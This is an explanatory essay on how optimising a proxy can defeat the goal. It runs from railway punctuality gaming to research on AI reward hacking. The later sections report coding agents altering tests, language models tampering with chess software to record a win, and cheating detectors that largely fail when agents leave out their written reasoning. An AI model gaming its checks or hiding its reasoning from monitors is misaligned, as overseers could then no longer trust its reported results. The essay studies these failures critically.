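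It also matters whether the same people are late every day. If the 50-minute delays on line B affect ten people at random each day, each passenger can expect two in a month of 20 working days. If they always affect the ten people who live beyond the last reliable connection, those ten are late every day and the other 90 never are. The daily figures and the monthly average are the same in both cases. One London passenger told Transport Focus that an occasional delay was an annoyance, but the same delay every day was "more than annoying".

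### Five ways to improve the figures

An operator can improve a delay figure without improving the service. The table assumes that train punctuality excludes cancelled trains, as Deutsche Bahn's measure does, and that average passenger delay includes everyone who set out on the original timetable.

| Manoeuvre | Train punctuality | Excess wait time | Average passenger delay | What passengers lose |
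|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the timetable | Improves | No direct change | Improves | Time on every journey, even on good days |
| Skip stops | Improves, unless a skipped stop counts as late | Worse at the skipped stops, often better further on | Depends on how many people wanted those stops | Their stop, and the time it takes to travel back |
| Cancel a late train | Improves | Usually worse | Improves only if it spares other trains enough delay | Their train, and perhaps a seat on the next one |
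| Turn back early | Improves if the return trip can now start on time | Worse beyond the turning point, often better on the way back | Depends on how many people were going further | The last part of their journey |
| Close a lightly used line | Improves if the line was less punctual than the rest | Improves if waits there were worse than elsewhere | Improves if its passengers were later than average | The service itself |

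Cancelling a late train can be the right decision. Suppose a train with 200 people on board is 40 minutes late and would hold up three trains behind it, each carrying 300 people, by 10 minutes. If the operator cancels it, its passengers arrive 70 minutes late on a later train and the trains behind run on time:

keep running: 200 × 40 + 900 × 10 = 17,000 passenger-minutes

cancel: 200 × 70 = 14,000 passenger-minutes

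With only one train behind, keeping the late train running would cause 11,000 passenger-minutes of delay and cancelling it would still cause 14,000, so it should keep running. But cancelling improves train punctuality in both cases, and would even with no trains behind, because it removes a late train from the count. *On a Rail Transportation Model with Scheduled Services* analyses this choice for a single station and derives a formula for passengers' average wait, which should be the basis for the decision.

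### Deutsche Bahn's cancelled trains

On 16 September 2025, the heavily delayed ICE 616 express from Munich to Hamburg ended its journey at Cologne. The official reason was a sudden staff shortage. According to UNIAN's *Німецьку залізницю спіймали на "спекуляціях" з графіком*, which relays a Der Spiegel investigation, the control centre wrote in a work chat that it had cancelled the train from Cologne onward to improve the statistics. The passengers had to change trains, and the ICE ran empty for more than 400 km to Hamburg.

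blue News' *Deutsche Bahn cancels trains to improve statistics* (2025), which summarises the same investigation, gives the company's reply. Deutsche Bahn said that passengers on a very late train can sometimes switch to one running on time, and that cancelling the late train can protect others from delay. It called the wording in the internal messages incorrect and said it had contacted an employee about it. It didn't explain why its statistics leave out cancelled trains.

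The argument about protecting other trains is sound in general, but it fits ICE 616 badly, because the empty train still used the track to Hamburg. A staff shortage could explain why the train ran empty, since it would then need a driver but no crew for passengers, but it wouldn't explain the message. Deutsche Bahn described such cases as isolated, while employees told Der Spiegel that they were routine, and neither side gave a count.

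The total number of cancellations has risen. *Zahl der Zugausfälle im Fernverkehr stark gestiegen*, an agency report on Deutsche Bahn's internal data, puts the number of long-distance trains affected at 107 a day from January to May 2026, up from 57 a year earlier. That count includes trains that ended early or ran with a section missing. Deutsche Bahn disputed the 107 because the count left out some replacement trains, and gave a figure of just under 81. It said 3.4 per cent of trains didn't run at all, compared with 1.3 per cent a year earlier. These totals don't show why the trains were cancelled.

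A punctuality figure depends on how the operator counts cancelled trains. Deutsche Bahn reported that 58.7 per cent of long-distance trains were on time in the first half of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Въпреки шефски обещания под 60% от влаковете в Германия спазват разписанията*. If 3.4 per cent of planned trains didn't run and the company had counted them all as late, the figure would have been about 56.7 per cent. That two-point difference is large given that the company's target for the year was just over 60 per cent.

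Deutsche Bahn prefers to cite a different measure, passenger punctuality, which is the share of passengers who arrive less than 15 minutes late. It was 66.7 per cent in August 2025. Because the measure includes people whose trains the company cancelled, it removes most of the incentive to cancel trains to improve the figures, but it doesn't lead to the right decision either. In the example above, passenger punctuality is the same whether or not the operator cancels the train. The 200 passengers are already past the 15-minute limit, so making them 70 minutes late instead of 40 doesn't change the figure, and neither does sparing the other 900 a 10-minute delay.

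### Skipped stops and passing buses

Skipping a stop in effect cancels the train for everyone who wanted to get on or off there. Timmler's *Halt entfällt* describes a student who boarded ICE 789 in Hamburg for Göttingen, where the train was due at 13.59 but did not stop. The article links such decisions to Deutsche Bahn's efforts to improve punctuality and spread passengers more evenly between trains.

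Britain's official statistics count a train that misses one or more stops as half a cancellation if it covers more than half its route. In the Transport Focus survey, 57 per cent of passengers said that any missed stop should count as a full cancellation. The statistics don't count a train as cancelled if the operator removes it from the timetable by 22:00 the night before. Only 30 per cent of passengers were comfortable with that, although 72 per cent would accept it for trains removed three months ahead. People can plan around a change with three months' notice, but by the night before they may already have bought a ticket.

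According to a well-known story, buses between Bagnall and Hanley, in Staffordshire, drove past queues of passengers in 1976 because stopping would have disrupted the timetable. The story is best treated as unverified, but people certainly made similar complaints. In April 1943 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Worcester Street Buses*, a letter from a reader who signed as Half-Way Stop. The writer complained that, after two full buses, a third had passed the stop with room for at least three more people, and asked whether the timetable mattered more than the passengers. The letter gives only one side, and the driver may have had another reason, but a driver judged only on keeping to time has a reason to pass waiting passengers even when the bus has room.

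### Would passengers prefer fewer trains?

Deutsche Bahn is considering running fewer trains so that the rest run on time. Only 52.4 per cent of its long-distance trains were punctual in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Deutsche Bahn considers cutting services to improve punctuality*. In 2025, more than a tenth of its trains used sections of track loaded to over 115 per cent. The company has appointed an expert commission to work out how many trains the network can carry. Enak Ferlemann, a commission member who also sits on DB InfraGO's supervisory board, gave the example of an hourly express between Berlin and Hamburg instead of a half-hourly one. Європейська правда's *У Німеччині розглядають скорочення кількості поїздів з метою підвищення пунктуальності* (2026) quotes him as saying that people would rather have fewer trains if they were on time.

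The British survey suggests otherwise. Passengers chose between keeping trains on schedule and running an extra train, which would make service more frequent and less crowded but might harm punctuality. Seven in ten chose the extra train, though commuters were less keen than others. This doesn't prove Ferlemann wrong about German passengers, because the question combined the extra train with a better chance of a seat and Britain's railways differ from Germany's. But it is a reason to test his claim before cutting the service.

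Average passenger delay would leave out some of the harm done by cutting trains. If people want to leave Berlin at times spread evenly through the day, the next train is on average 15 minutes away with a half-hourly service and 30 minutes away with an hourly one. Waiting the extra 15 minutes is less unpleasant at home than on a platform, but it still postpones the arrival. If the change to an hourly service reduced average delay by 10 minutes, people would still reach Hamburg an average of 5 minutes later than before, relative to when they wanted to set out.

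It is also undecided whether cuts should start with the most delayed trains or with those that cause the most delay to others, as mofair's *Weichen stellen* (2026), a newsletter from an association of Deutsche Bahn's competitors, pointed out in March. Cutting the most delayed trains would improve the punctuality figure immediately, but cutting those that delay others would do more for the remaining passengers. Transport Minister Steffen Bilger regards cuts as a last resort, according to UA.News' *German Transport Minister Bilger does not rule out service cuts*, and the commission should report early in 2027.

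Survey answers also depend on the options offered. When Transport Focus asked passengers to choose the most important of four improvements, 39 per cent chose better punctuality, 36 per cent fewer cancellations, 19 per cent fewer days of major disruption and 6 per cent getting a seat more often. When it asked only about long-distance journeys and combined cancellations with widespread disruption, 64 per cent chose punctuality and 36 per cent chose the combined option. An operator therefore couldn't simply use either set of percentages as weights in an objective.

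### From a goal to a set of variables

Shi and Knox next look for at least one measurable outcome variable for each fundamental objective. For a driving task, they measure time by trip length in seconds and discomfort by a passenger's satisfaction score. A transit operator might measure speed by planned journey time, reliability by delay at the destination, comfort by the share of passengers with a seat, and cost by the fare.

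They then look for the cheapest set of variables to measure that covers everything the designer cares about. A variable is covered if it is in the set, or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose crowding depends only on how many trains run and how many people turn up. The designer could then cover crowding by counting both, without counting seats, but counting only the trains would not be enough. The designer has to know the causes, which passengers' choices complicate on a railway. Given a diagram of causes and the cost of each measurement, an algorithm finds the cheapest set by computing a minimum cut, the kind of calculation that Gatto, Glaus and colleagues used to decide which trains to hold.

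The last step sets the weights by asking someone to compare invented outcomes. Let a planned minute of travel cost a passenger *a* and a minute of delay cost *b*. A passenger who prefers a 40-minute journey that is always on time to a 32-minute one that runs 4 minutes late has shown that

40a ≤ 32a + 4b, so b ≥ 2a

If the same passenger prefers the late journey once the punctual one takes 42 minutes, then

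42a ≥ 32a + 4b, so b ≤ 2.5a

Two answers have narrowed the weight of a late minute to between 2 and 2.5 planned minutes. Shi and Knox choose each question to rule out as much of the remaining range as possible, so they need few questions. They prove results about the method's efficiency but report no experiments with it. The method also doesn't determine whose answers to use, and younger and older British passengers would give different ones.

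A single set of weights may not suit a whole network either. *Understanding relations of objectives in railway timetabling* (Brugger, Pellegrini and Corman, 2025) studies a tool that the Swiss railway SBB uses to fit extra trains into an existing timetable. The tool adds up eight weighted objectives, none of which counts passengers. They include short running time, few unplanned stops and no conflicts, meaning no two trains on the same track at once. The standard weights for an extra train make ten minutes of conflict count 10,000 times as much as ten minutes of running time, which amounts to a ban on conflicts.

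Brugger and colleagues had the tool fit an extra train into each of 18 two-hour windows, in both directions, on three corridors, then checked which objectives were correlated across the resulting 108 timetables. No two of the eight objectives were linearly correlated on all three corridors. The strongest overall correlation was between reserve (spare driving time) and stability (a preference for keeping the same solution when nothing important is at stake). It was −0.80 across all the timetables and −0.84 between Vevey and Visp, but −0.21 and −0.13 on the other two corridors, too weak to distinguish from chance with 36 timetables each.

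The preliminary study used fixed weights and tested only for linear relationships. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a planner can't assume that two objectives always move together and drop one of them, and weights tuned on one corridor may balance the objectives differently on another.

### Do several measures together close the gap?

Delay is still worth measuring despite these faults. Deutsche Bahn's long-distance punctuality fell from 74.4 per cent in 2015 to 62.5 in 2024 and 60.1 in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *German railway punctuality deteriorated further in 2025* (2026). Cancelling late trains raises that figure, so cancellations can't explain the fall. Even a flawed measure showed for years that the network was in trouble. Published figures also help people hold companies to account. Britain's rail regulator used the Transport Focus research to choose the measures by which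 it will judge the company that runs the tracks, and one passenger thought operators would try harder if the public could see them ranked below their rivals.

A better measure of delay can capture some of what the average leaves out. Denti and Burroni (2023), in *Delay Indices for Train Punctuality*, combine a train's delays at several points along its route into one figure in minutes, so arriving on time at the end doesn't cancel earlier delays. Their indices still describe trains that run on a given timetable.

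Shi and Knox's remedy for gaming is to use a varied set of proxies, so that gaming all of them at once would require doing something close to what the designer wanted. Suppose an operator publishes four figures: punctuality, with cancelled trains and skipped stops counted as late; average passenger delay; planned journey times; and the number of passengers on each line. No manoeuvre in the table improves all four. Padding the timetable lengthens planned journey times. Cancelling a train, skipping a stop or turning back early lowers punctuality, and closing a line removes its passengers from the published total.

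That makes the manoeuvres easier to detect, but it doesn't tell the operator what to do. The justified cancellation in the example above saves 3,000 passenger-minutes, yet it counts as a late train just like the unjustified one. If padding cuts average delay by 3 minutes and lengthens every journey by 3, someone still has to decide whether that is an improvement. Adding the figures together doesn't avoid that decision, because someone has to choose how to weight them.

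In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) rejects the assumption that engineers can discover a definition of the good and encode it in a tool. Writing about fleets of self-driving cars, he argues that the tool changes how people live and what they expect from roads. He proposes monitoring proxies for these wider effects and continuing public deliberation about what the system is for. The objection applies less strongly to transit, because an operator can know that running an empty train past waiting passengers is bad without a complete definition of good service. But a new timetable changes where people live and work, so passengers' answers about the old one may not settle whether the new one is better.

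Passenger numbers are also a weak guide to why people stopped riding. A line can lose riders because its trains are late, fares have gone up or a factory has closed, and the count is the same in each case. To find out the reason, the operator would have to ask people who no longer use its trains.

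## How optimising a proxy can defeat the goal

Cancelling a late train improves a punctuality figure without getting anyone to their destination sooner. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), his original remark was that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

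Neither wording explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a planner simulates several timetables and predicts how many minutes each would save passengers compared with the average of the set. Let G be a timetable's true saving, ξ the simulator's error, and M = G + ξ the prediction. Assume that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance.

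If the prediction for a timetable is m, its expected true saving and its expected error must add up to m:

E[G | M = m] + E[ξ | M = m] = m

G and ξ have the same distribution and contribute to M in the same way, so the two expectations must be equal. Each is half of m:

E[G | M = m] = m/2

A predicted saving of 3 minutes therefore gives an actual saving of 1.5 minutes on average. If G and ξ have different variances, the fraction is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) instead of a half.

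On average, the chosen timetable will save passengers less time than the planner predicted, but it will still save them some. If the true saving G and the prediction error ξ each have a standard deviation of 1 minute, the best-scoring of 30 timetables has an average predicted saving of 2.9 minutes and an average true saving of 1.4. With 1,000 timetables, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3 minutes, so the true saving grows along with the gap between the two.

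*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule provides the correction. The correction changes the decision when some predictions are more reliable than others. It reduces a prediction of 3 minutes from the simulator above to 1.5 minutes. It reduces a prediction of 2 minutes from a better simulator, with a quarter of the error variance, to 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 minutes, so the planner should choose the timetable with the lower original prediction.

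Normally distributed errors do relatively little harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model, M = G + ξ, and show that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring candidates.

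A rare software bug has a similar effect. Suppose one timetable in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it a predicted saving of 60 minutes, regardless of its actual saving. A planner who tries 30 timetables has a 97 per cent chance of avoiding the fault and ends up with one that saves about 1.4 minutes. A planner who tries 10,000 will almost certainly choose a faulty one, which on average saves nothing. More searching makes the choice worse, as it did for a different reason in Pearl's board-splitting game.

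Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Slater's line for chess, average result = 0.086 + 1.658 M, where M is now the lead in mobility, came from masters' games with level material. At M = 0.6 it predicts an average result of 1.08, but winning every game would give only 1. The relationship must change before that point, and a program that chooses every move to raise its mobility may well reach positions where the line no longer holds. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sharp.

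In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Suppose passengers wait less at bus stops with shelters because the operator built its shelters on the busiest and most frequent routes. Shelters then predict short waits quite well, but building more of them won't make a bus come sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that predicts quality may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

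Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the proxy for their own purposes, such as a railway control centre that cancels trains to improve its statistics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect it in their experiments because they thought the language models of 2022 weren't capable enough. They warned that later models might be, and that the trends they measured might then no longer hold.

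### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage an agent can do when its objective includes only some of the things people care about. Suppose a transit operator divides a budget of 10 between punctuality and coverage (how much of the city its network reaches). Passengers need both, so the value of the service to them is the product of the two.

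| Spent on punctuality | Spent on coverage | Value to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The operator starts with 3 and 7 and tells its planning software to maximise punctuality. At first, the value rises from 21 to 25, and anyone who checked the software at that stage would conclude that punctuality was an excellent proxy. But the software keeps moving money towards punctuality until the service is perfectly punctual but useless.

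Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any proxy that rises with each of the attributes it includes. They prove that if an agent optimising such a proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. For example, if a transit agent's proxy includes punctuality but omits coverage, the agent can't settle while any coverage is left, because it could still give up a little of it for more punctuality.

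Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. If the value to passengers were the sum of punctuality and coverage, every row of the table would be worth 10, and how the operator divided the money wouldn't matter. The harm arises because the table uses their product instead, so each extra unit of punctuality adds less value as coverage shrinks.

Their second theorem states when the loss has no limit. For any level of value, however low, the agent will eventually push the world below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The example doesn't go that far, since coverage can't drop below zero and neither can the value. The theorem needs several assumptions:

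- People's utility increases continuously with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and the agent can always give up some of one attribute to get more of another.
- The agent keeps optimising the same proxy until it can't improve it any further, or improves it without limit.
- For any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level.

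The last assumption usually holds because of diminishing returns. As an agent raises one attribute, each further unit is worth less to people or uses up more resources, so a trade that was worthwhile at first eventually becomes a loss.

The second and third assumptions are the easiest to question. A dispatcher who can only decide whether to hold trains for connections cannot spend the coverage budget, and a manager would probably notice the network shrinking before it disappeared.

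Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain, but in the example the software could do nothing, because the budget is fully spent and more punctuality would mean less coverage. It is also hard to tell an agent to preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for people to change the objective as they go. When punctuality is 3 and coverage is 7, another unit of punctuality adds 7 to the product and another unit of coverage adds only 3, so the operator should ask for punctuality. When both are 5, they add the same amount and the operator should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the objective this way steadily improves the outcome if the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on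 it. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. They proved these results for their model and did not test them on a working system.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order. If no such pair exists, the proxy is completely safe to optimise, because a change that raises it can never lower the true reward.

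Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe, because switching to a set of rooms that scores higher on it never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that values all three rooms equally can also be hackable if their real values differ. It is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

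Even a safe proxy can become hackable once the agent can act at random. Suppose three timetables are worth 2, 1 and 0 to passengers, and a proxy scores them 2, 0 and 0. The proxy scores the middle and worst timetables the same, but it never ranks any two in the wrong order. Suppose the operator then picks a timetable at random each morning, with a 40 per cent chance of the best and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. This policy averages 0.8 on both scales. It therefore scores higher on the proxy than the middle timetable (0.8 against 0), even though it is worth less to passengers (0.8 against 1).

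Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe from this kind of failure only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly as high as possible, or that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help.

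Restricting the agent to a fixed, finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as the policies don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. Such a proxy may still be hard to find or measure.

The definition is very strict, which limits the conclusions it supports. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no training method would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that designers should limit how hard a system optimises or which policies it can choose, and validate the resulting policy before anyone uses it.

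### How much a very capable agent would need to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information an objective must contain to keep a very capable agent from doing serious harm. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent learns how its environment works, then carries out the policy with the highest expected score.

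In one model of this problem, a catastrophe is a result much worse than an agent would achieve if it knew nothing, and the danger comes from the agent's competence. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. An extremely capable robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and almost none of the possible rearrangements would be good for people.

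Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designer's true preferences that the objective must contain if the agent is to stay above a safety threshold:

information ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D is a number that grows as good outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by p because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to rank a long list of them correctly.

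Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could supply. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues think that for an agent maintaining a company's software, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The alarming conclusion depends on those estimates as well as on the theorem.

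The theorem also assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, whereas real preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes a 40-minute delay will dislike one of 41 minutes, and these regularities let an objective cover many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, with identical values inside a group and independent values between groups, which they call an extreme form of generalisation. The theorem also requires the values to be independent of which results the agent can produce.

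A designer can usually patch a fault after finding it, and Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent would have too many possible faults for anyone to list in advance. They also prove that an agent under weaker optimisation pressure can do better than an uninformed one, however little information its objective contains. That result guarantees only that a suitable objective and amount of pressure exist, so a designer would still have to find them.

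### Speed as a reward in traffic

The theorems allow a proxy to work well with one set of available actions and fail with another. Traffic researchers have tried the same proxy, average speed, in two quite different settings.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a motorway where cars join from a slip road. A model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learning agent controlled the rest. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

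Some invented numbers show how stopping a car can raise the average speed but lengthen the average journey. Suppose nine cars are on a 2 km stretch of motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 80 seconds, and the average speed of all ten rises to 22.5. But if the stopped car still hasn't arrived after 600 seconds, the average journey is at least 132 seconds. Its journey time grows for as long as it waits, while its effect on the average speed stays the same.

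Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, managing an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, agents that scored better on the proxy did worse on the true objective, and in four of those the decline was abrupt. Three of the five failures were in traffic. One reward measured average speed, another measured speed only near the merge, and the third penalised lane changes too little. A reward that penalised acceleration too little did no harm.

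In most of these experiments, the proxy rose and fell with the true objective, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between the two. Average speed on the merging motorway was the only proxy with a negative correlation, so a designer who checked correlations to find bad proxies would have caught that failure and missed others.

Average speed was the best reward tested for training agents to run the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) built the simulation from three and a half months of sensor data. They trained ten agents with each reward, kept the best agent, and tested it on 100 simulated half-hours at each of three levels of traffic. The table gives the average time vehicles spent stopped, in seconds, for some of the rewards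 and for a standard controller that doesn't learn.

| Reward | Low traffic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by traffic level | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Short queues (total length, squared) | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
| Little time stopped | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Number of vehicles through the junction | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Standard controller, no learning | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

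The row for time stopped is surprising. The researchers rewarded these agents based on the same quantity they measured at the end, yet in heavy traffic the agents' vehicles waited nearly twice as long as those of the agents that learned from speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed is easier to learn from because it describes the junction at a single moment, whereas time stopped also depends on what happened earlier. A proxy can therefore be a better training signal than the quantity it replaces, as long as someone checks the result against the real objective.

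Counting the vehicles that got through the junction gave by far the worst results. This is probably because, unless the junction is overloaded, nearly every vehicle that arrives gets through eventually, so the total hardly depends on how well the lights work.

The Manchester simulation left out pedestrians, some of the researchers worked for the company that made the sensors, and the gaps between the best few rewards were small compared with the variation between tests. The failure of throughput as a reward and the advantage over the standard controller are much clearer than those gaps.

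### Why queues and travel time can come apart

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tried to avoid the guesswork by proving that one proxy was equivalent to the goal. They argue that an agent that minimises queues at a junction also minimises travel time. Every second that a car waits adds one to the length of the queue in that second, so adding up the queue lengths over time gives the total waiting time. For a group of N cars,

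average travel time = (τ × q)/N + l/μ

where τ is the time from the first arrival to the last departure, q is the average total queue during that time, l is the length of the road and μ is the speed of a car with nothing in its way.

If three cars wait 10, 20 and 30 seconds, the queue length summed over time is 60 car-seconds. Over 60 seconds, the queue averages one car. The average wait is 60/3 = 20 seconds, so if driving the road takes 20 seconds without waiting, the average travel time is 20 + 20 = 40 seconds.

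Zheng and colleagues treat τ in the equation as a constant, but it can depend on the lights. If better timing let the same three cars through in 40 seconds with 50 car-seconds of waiting, the average queue would rise to 1.25 cars while the average travel time fell to about 37 seconds. The agent therefore has to minimise the total of the queue lengths, not their average. The proof also covers only a single junction, and it assumes that future rewards count as much as immediate ones and that every car is either stopped or travelling at full speed.

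Zheng and colleagues then tested their method in simulations of 12 junctions with traffic data from three cities, and it had the shortest travel times at all of them. The rival methods also used different information about the traffic, so those results don't isolate the effect of the reward. In a separate test with steady traffic that did isolate it, vehicles took 32 seconds on average when the agent was rewarded for short queues and 106 seconds when it was rewarded for low delay.

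In Manchester, rewarding speed usually worked better than rewarding short queues. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues think this is because heavy traffic often creeps forward. A creeping car is losing time but isn't in the queue, so a reward for short queues ignores it. The equation assumes that there are no such cars. The Manchester agents also discounted the future steeply, with γ at 0.8, so a reward 21 decisions later counted for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.

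The motorway agent failed and the junction agent succeeded largely because of the actions available to each. The motorway agent could hold back a few cars and let many others go faster. The Manchester agent controlled only the lights, and if it kept a side road on red, stopped cars would accumulate there and lower the average speed. It also had only two signal settings, and the controller enforced safety rules such as a minimum green time. As in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, having fewer available policies leaves fewer ways for optimising the proxy to defeat the goal.

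Whether a proxy works also depends on the agent's ability. Speed looked like a good reward on the motorway until the networks were large enough to learn that stopping earned more reward. The Manchester result therefore applies to the agents and junction tested, and a designer who gave the agent more control or more training would have to test the reward again. Similarly, average transit delay may be a reasonable objective for software that decides whether to hold trains, but a poor one for software that can also rewrite the timetable.

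### Language models and automatic checks

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming problems with tests. The model writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes. These checks take little effort to run, give consistent results and need no human judge. But passing the tests is a proxy for writing a correct program. If the tests for a sorting program use five lists, a program that merely stores the five sorted lists will pass.

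An agent that can run commands on a computer may also be able to change the tests, because they are files. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that altered tests to improve their benchmark scores. They also imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and receives a reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could raise its score by weakening the protection.

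Optimising a proxy can defeat the goal even in chess, where the rules define a win exactly. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the models interfered with the game software instead of trying to outplay their opponent. The models only had to produce something that the software would record as a win.

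That experiment provides little evidence about how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the models had almost no chance of beating such an opponent honestly and the instruction to win didn't specify how. The experiment also didn't establish that training on automatically checked tasks caused the behaviour, although such training would reward cheating whenever the checks missed it.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. If a model cheats on some tasks, the estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts.

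It isn't obvious how to score attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the work honestly, and leaving them out changes the mix of tasks in the estimate. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 40 per cent if it counts as failure, and 57 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out.

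### Remedies that researchers have tested

One approach is to let the agent optimise and watch for signs that it has found an exploit. Pan and colleagues tested this on their traffic and epidemic simulations. They compared each policy's choices with those of a policy that people had checked and found acceptable, and flagged policies that behaved very differently. They scored each detector by how often it gave a bad policy a higher warning score than a good one, which would happen half the time by chance.

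The detectors' scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks, and none was best on all of them. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task. Pan and colleagues add that an agent trained to avoid triggering a detector may learn to fool it, so the detector becomes another proxy.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small neural network on a laptop to recognise cheating in records of AI agents doing computer tasks. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest attempts, it caught 83 per cent of the cheating. A large language model that read the same kind of record caught 71 per cent, and the researchers estimate it cost roughly 10,000 times as much to run.

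The detector relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers removed that text and left only the commands and their results, the detector caught 9 per cent of the cheating. A new version trained without the reasoning caught 23 per cent. An agent that cheated without writing down what it was doing would probably go undetected.

The 83 per cent may also be too high for agents in ordinary use. The agents in the data cheated because someone told them to. Another model then rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions, but the description of the data includes no such rewriting for the honest attempts. So the detector may have learned to recognise the rewriting as well as the cheating.

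False alarms are a problem even at that rate. If agents cheated in 1 per cent of 10,000 attempts, the detector would catch 83 of the 100 cases and also flag 495 honest attempts. About six in seven alarms would be false, so a person or a more expensive model would still have to check them.

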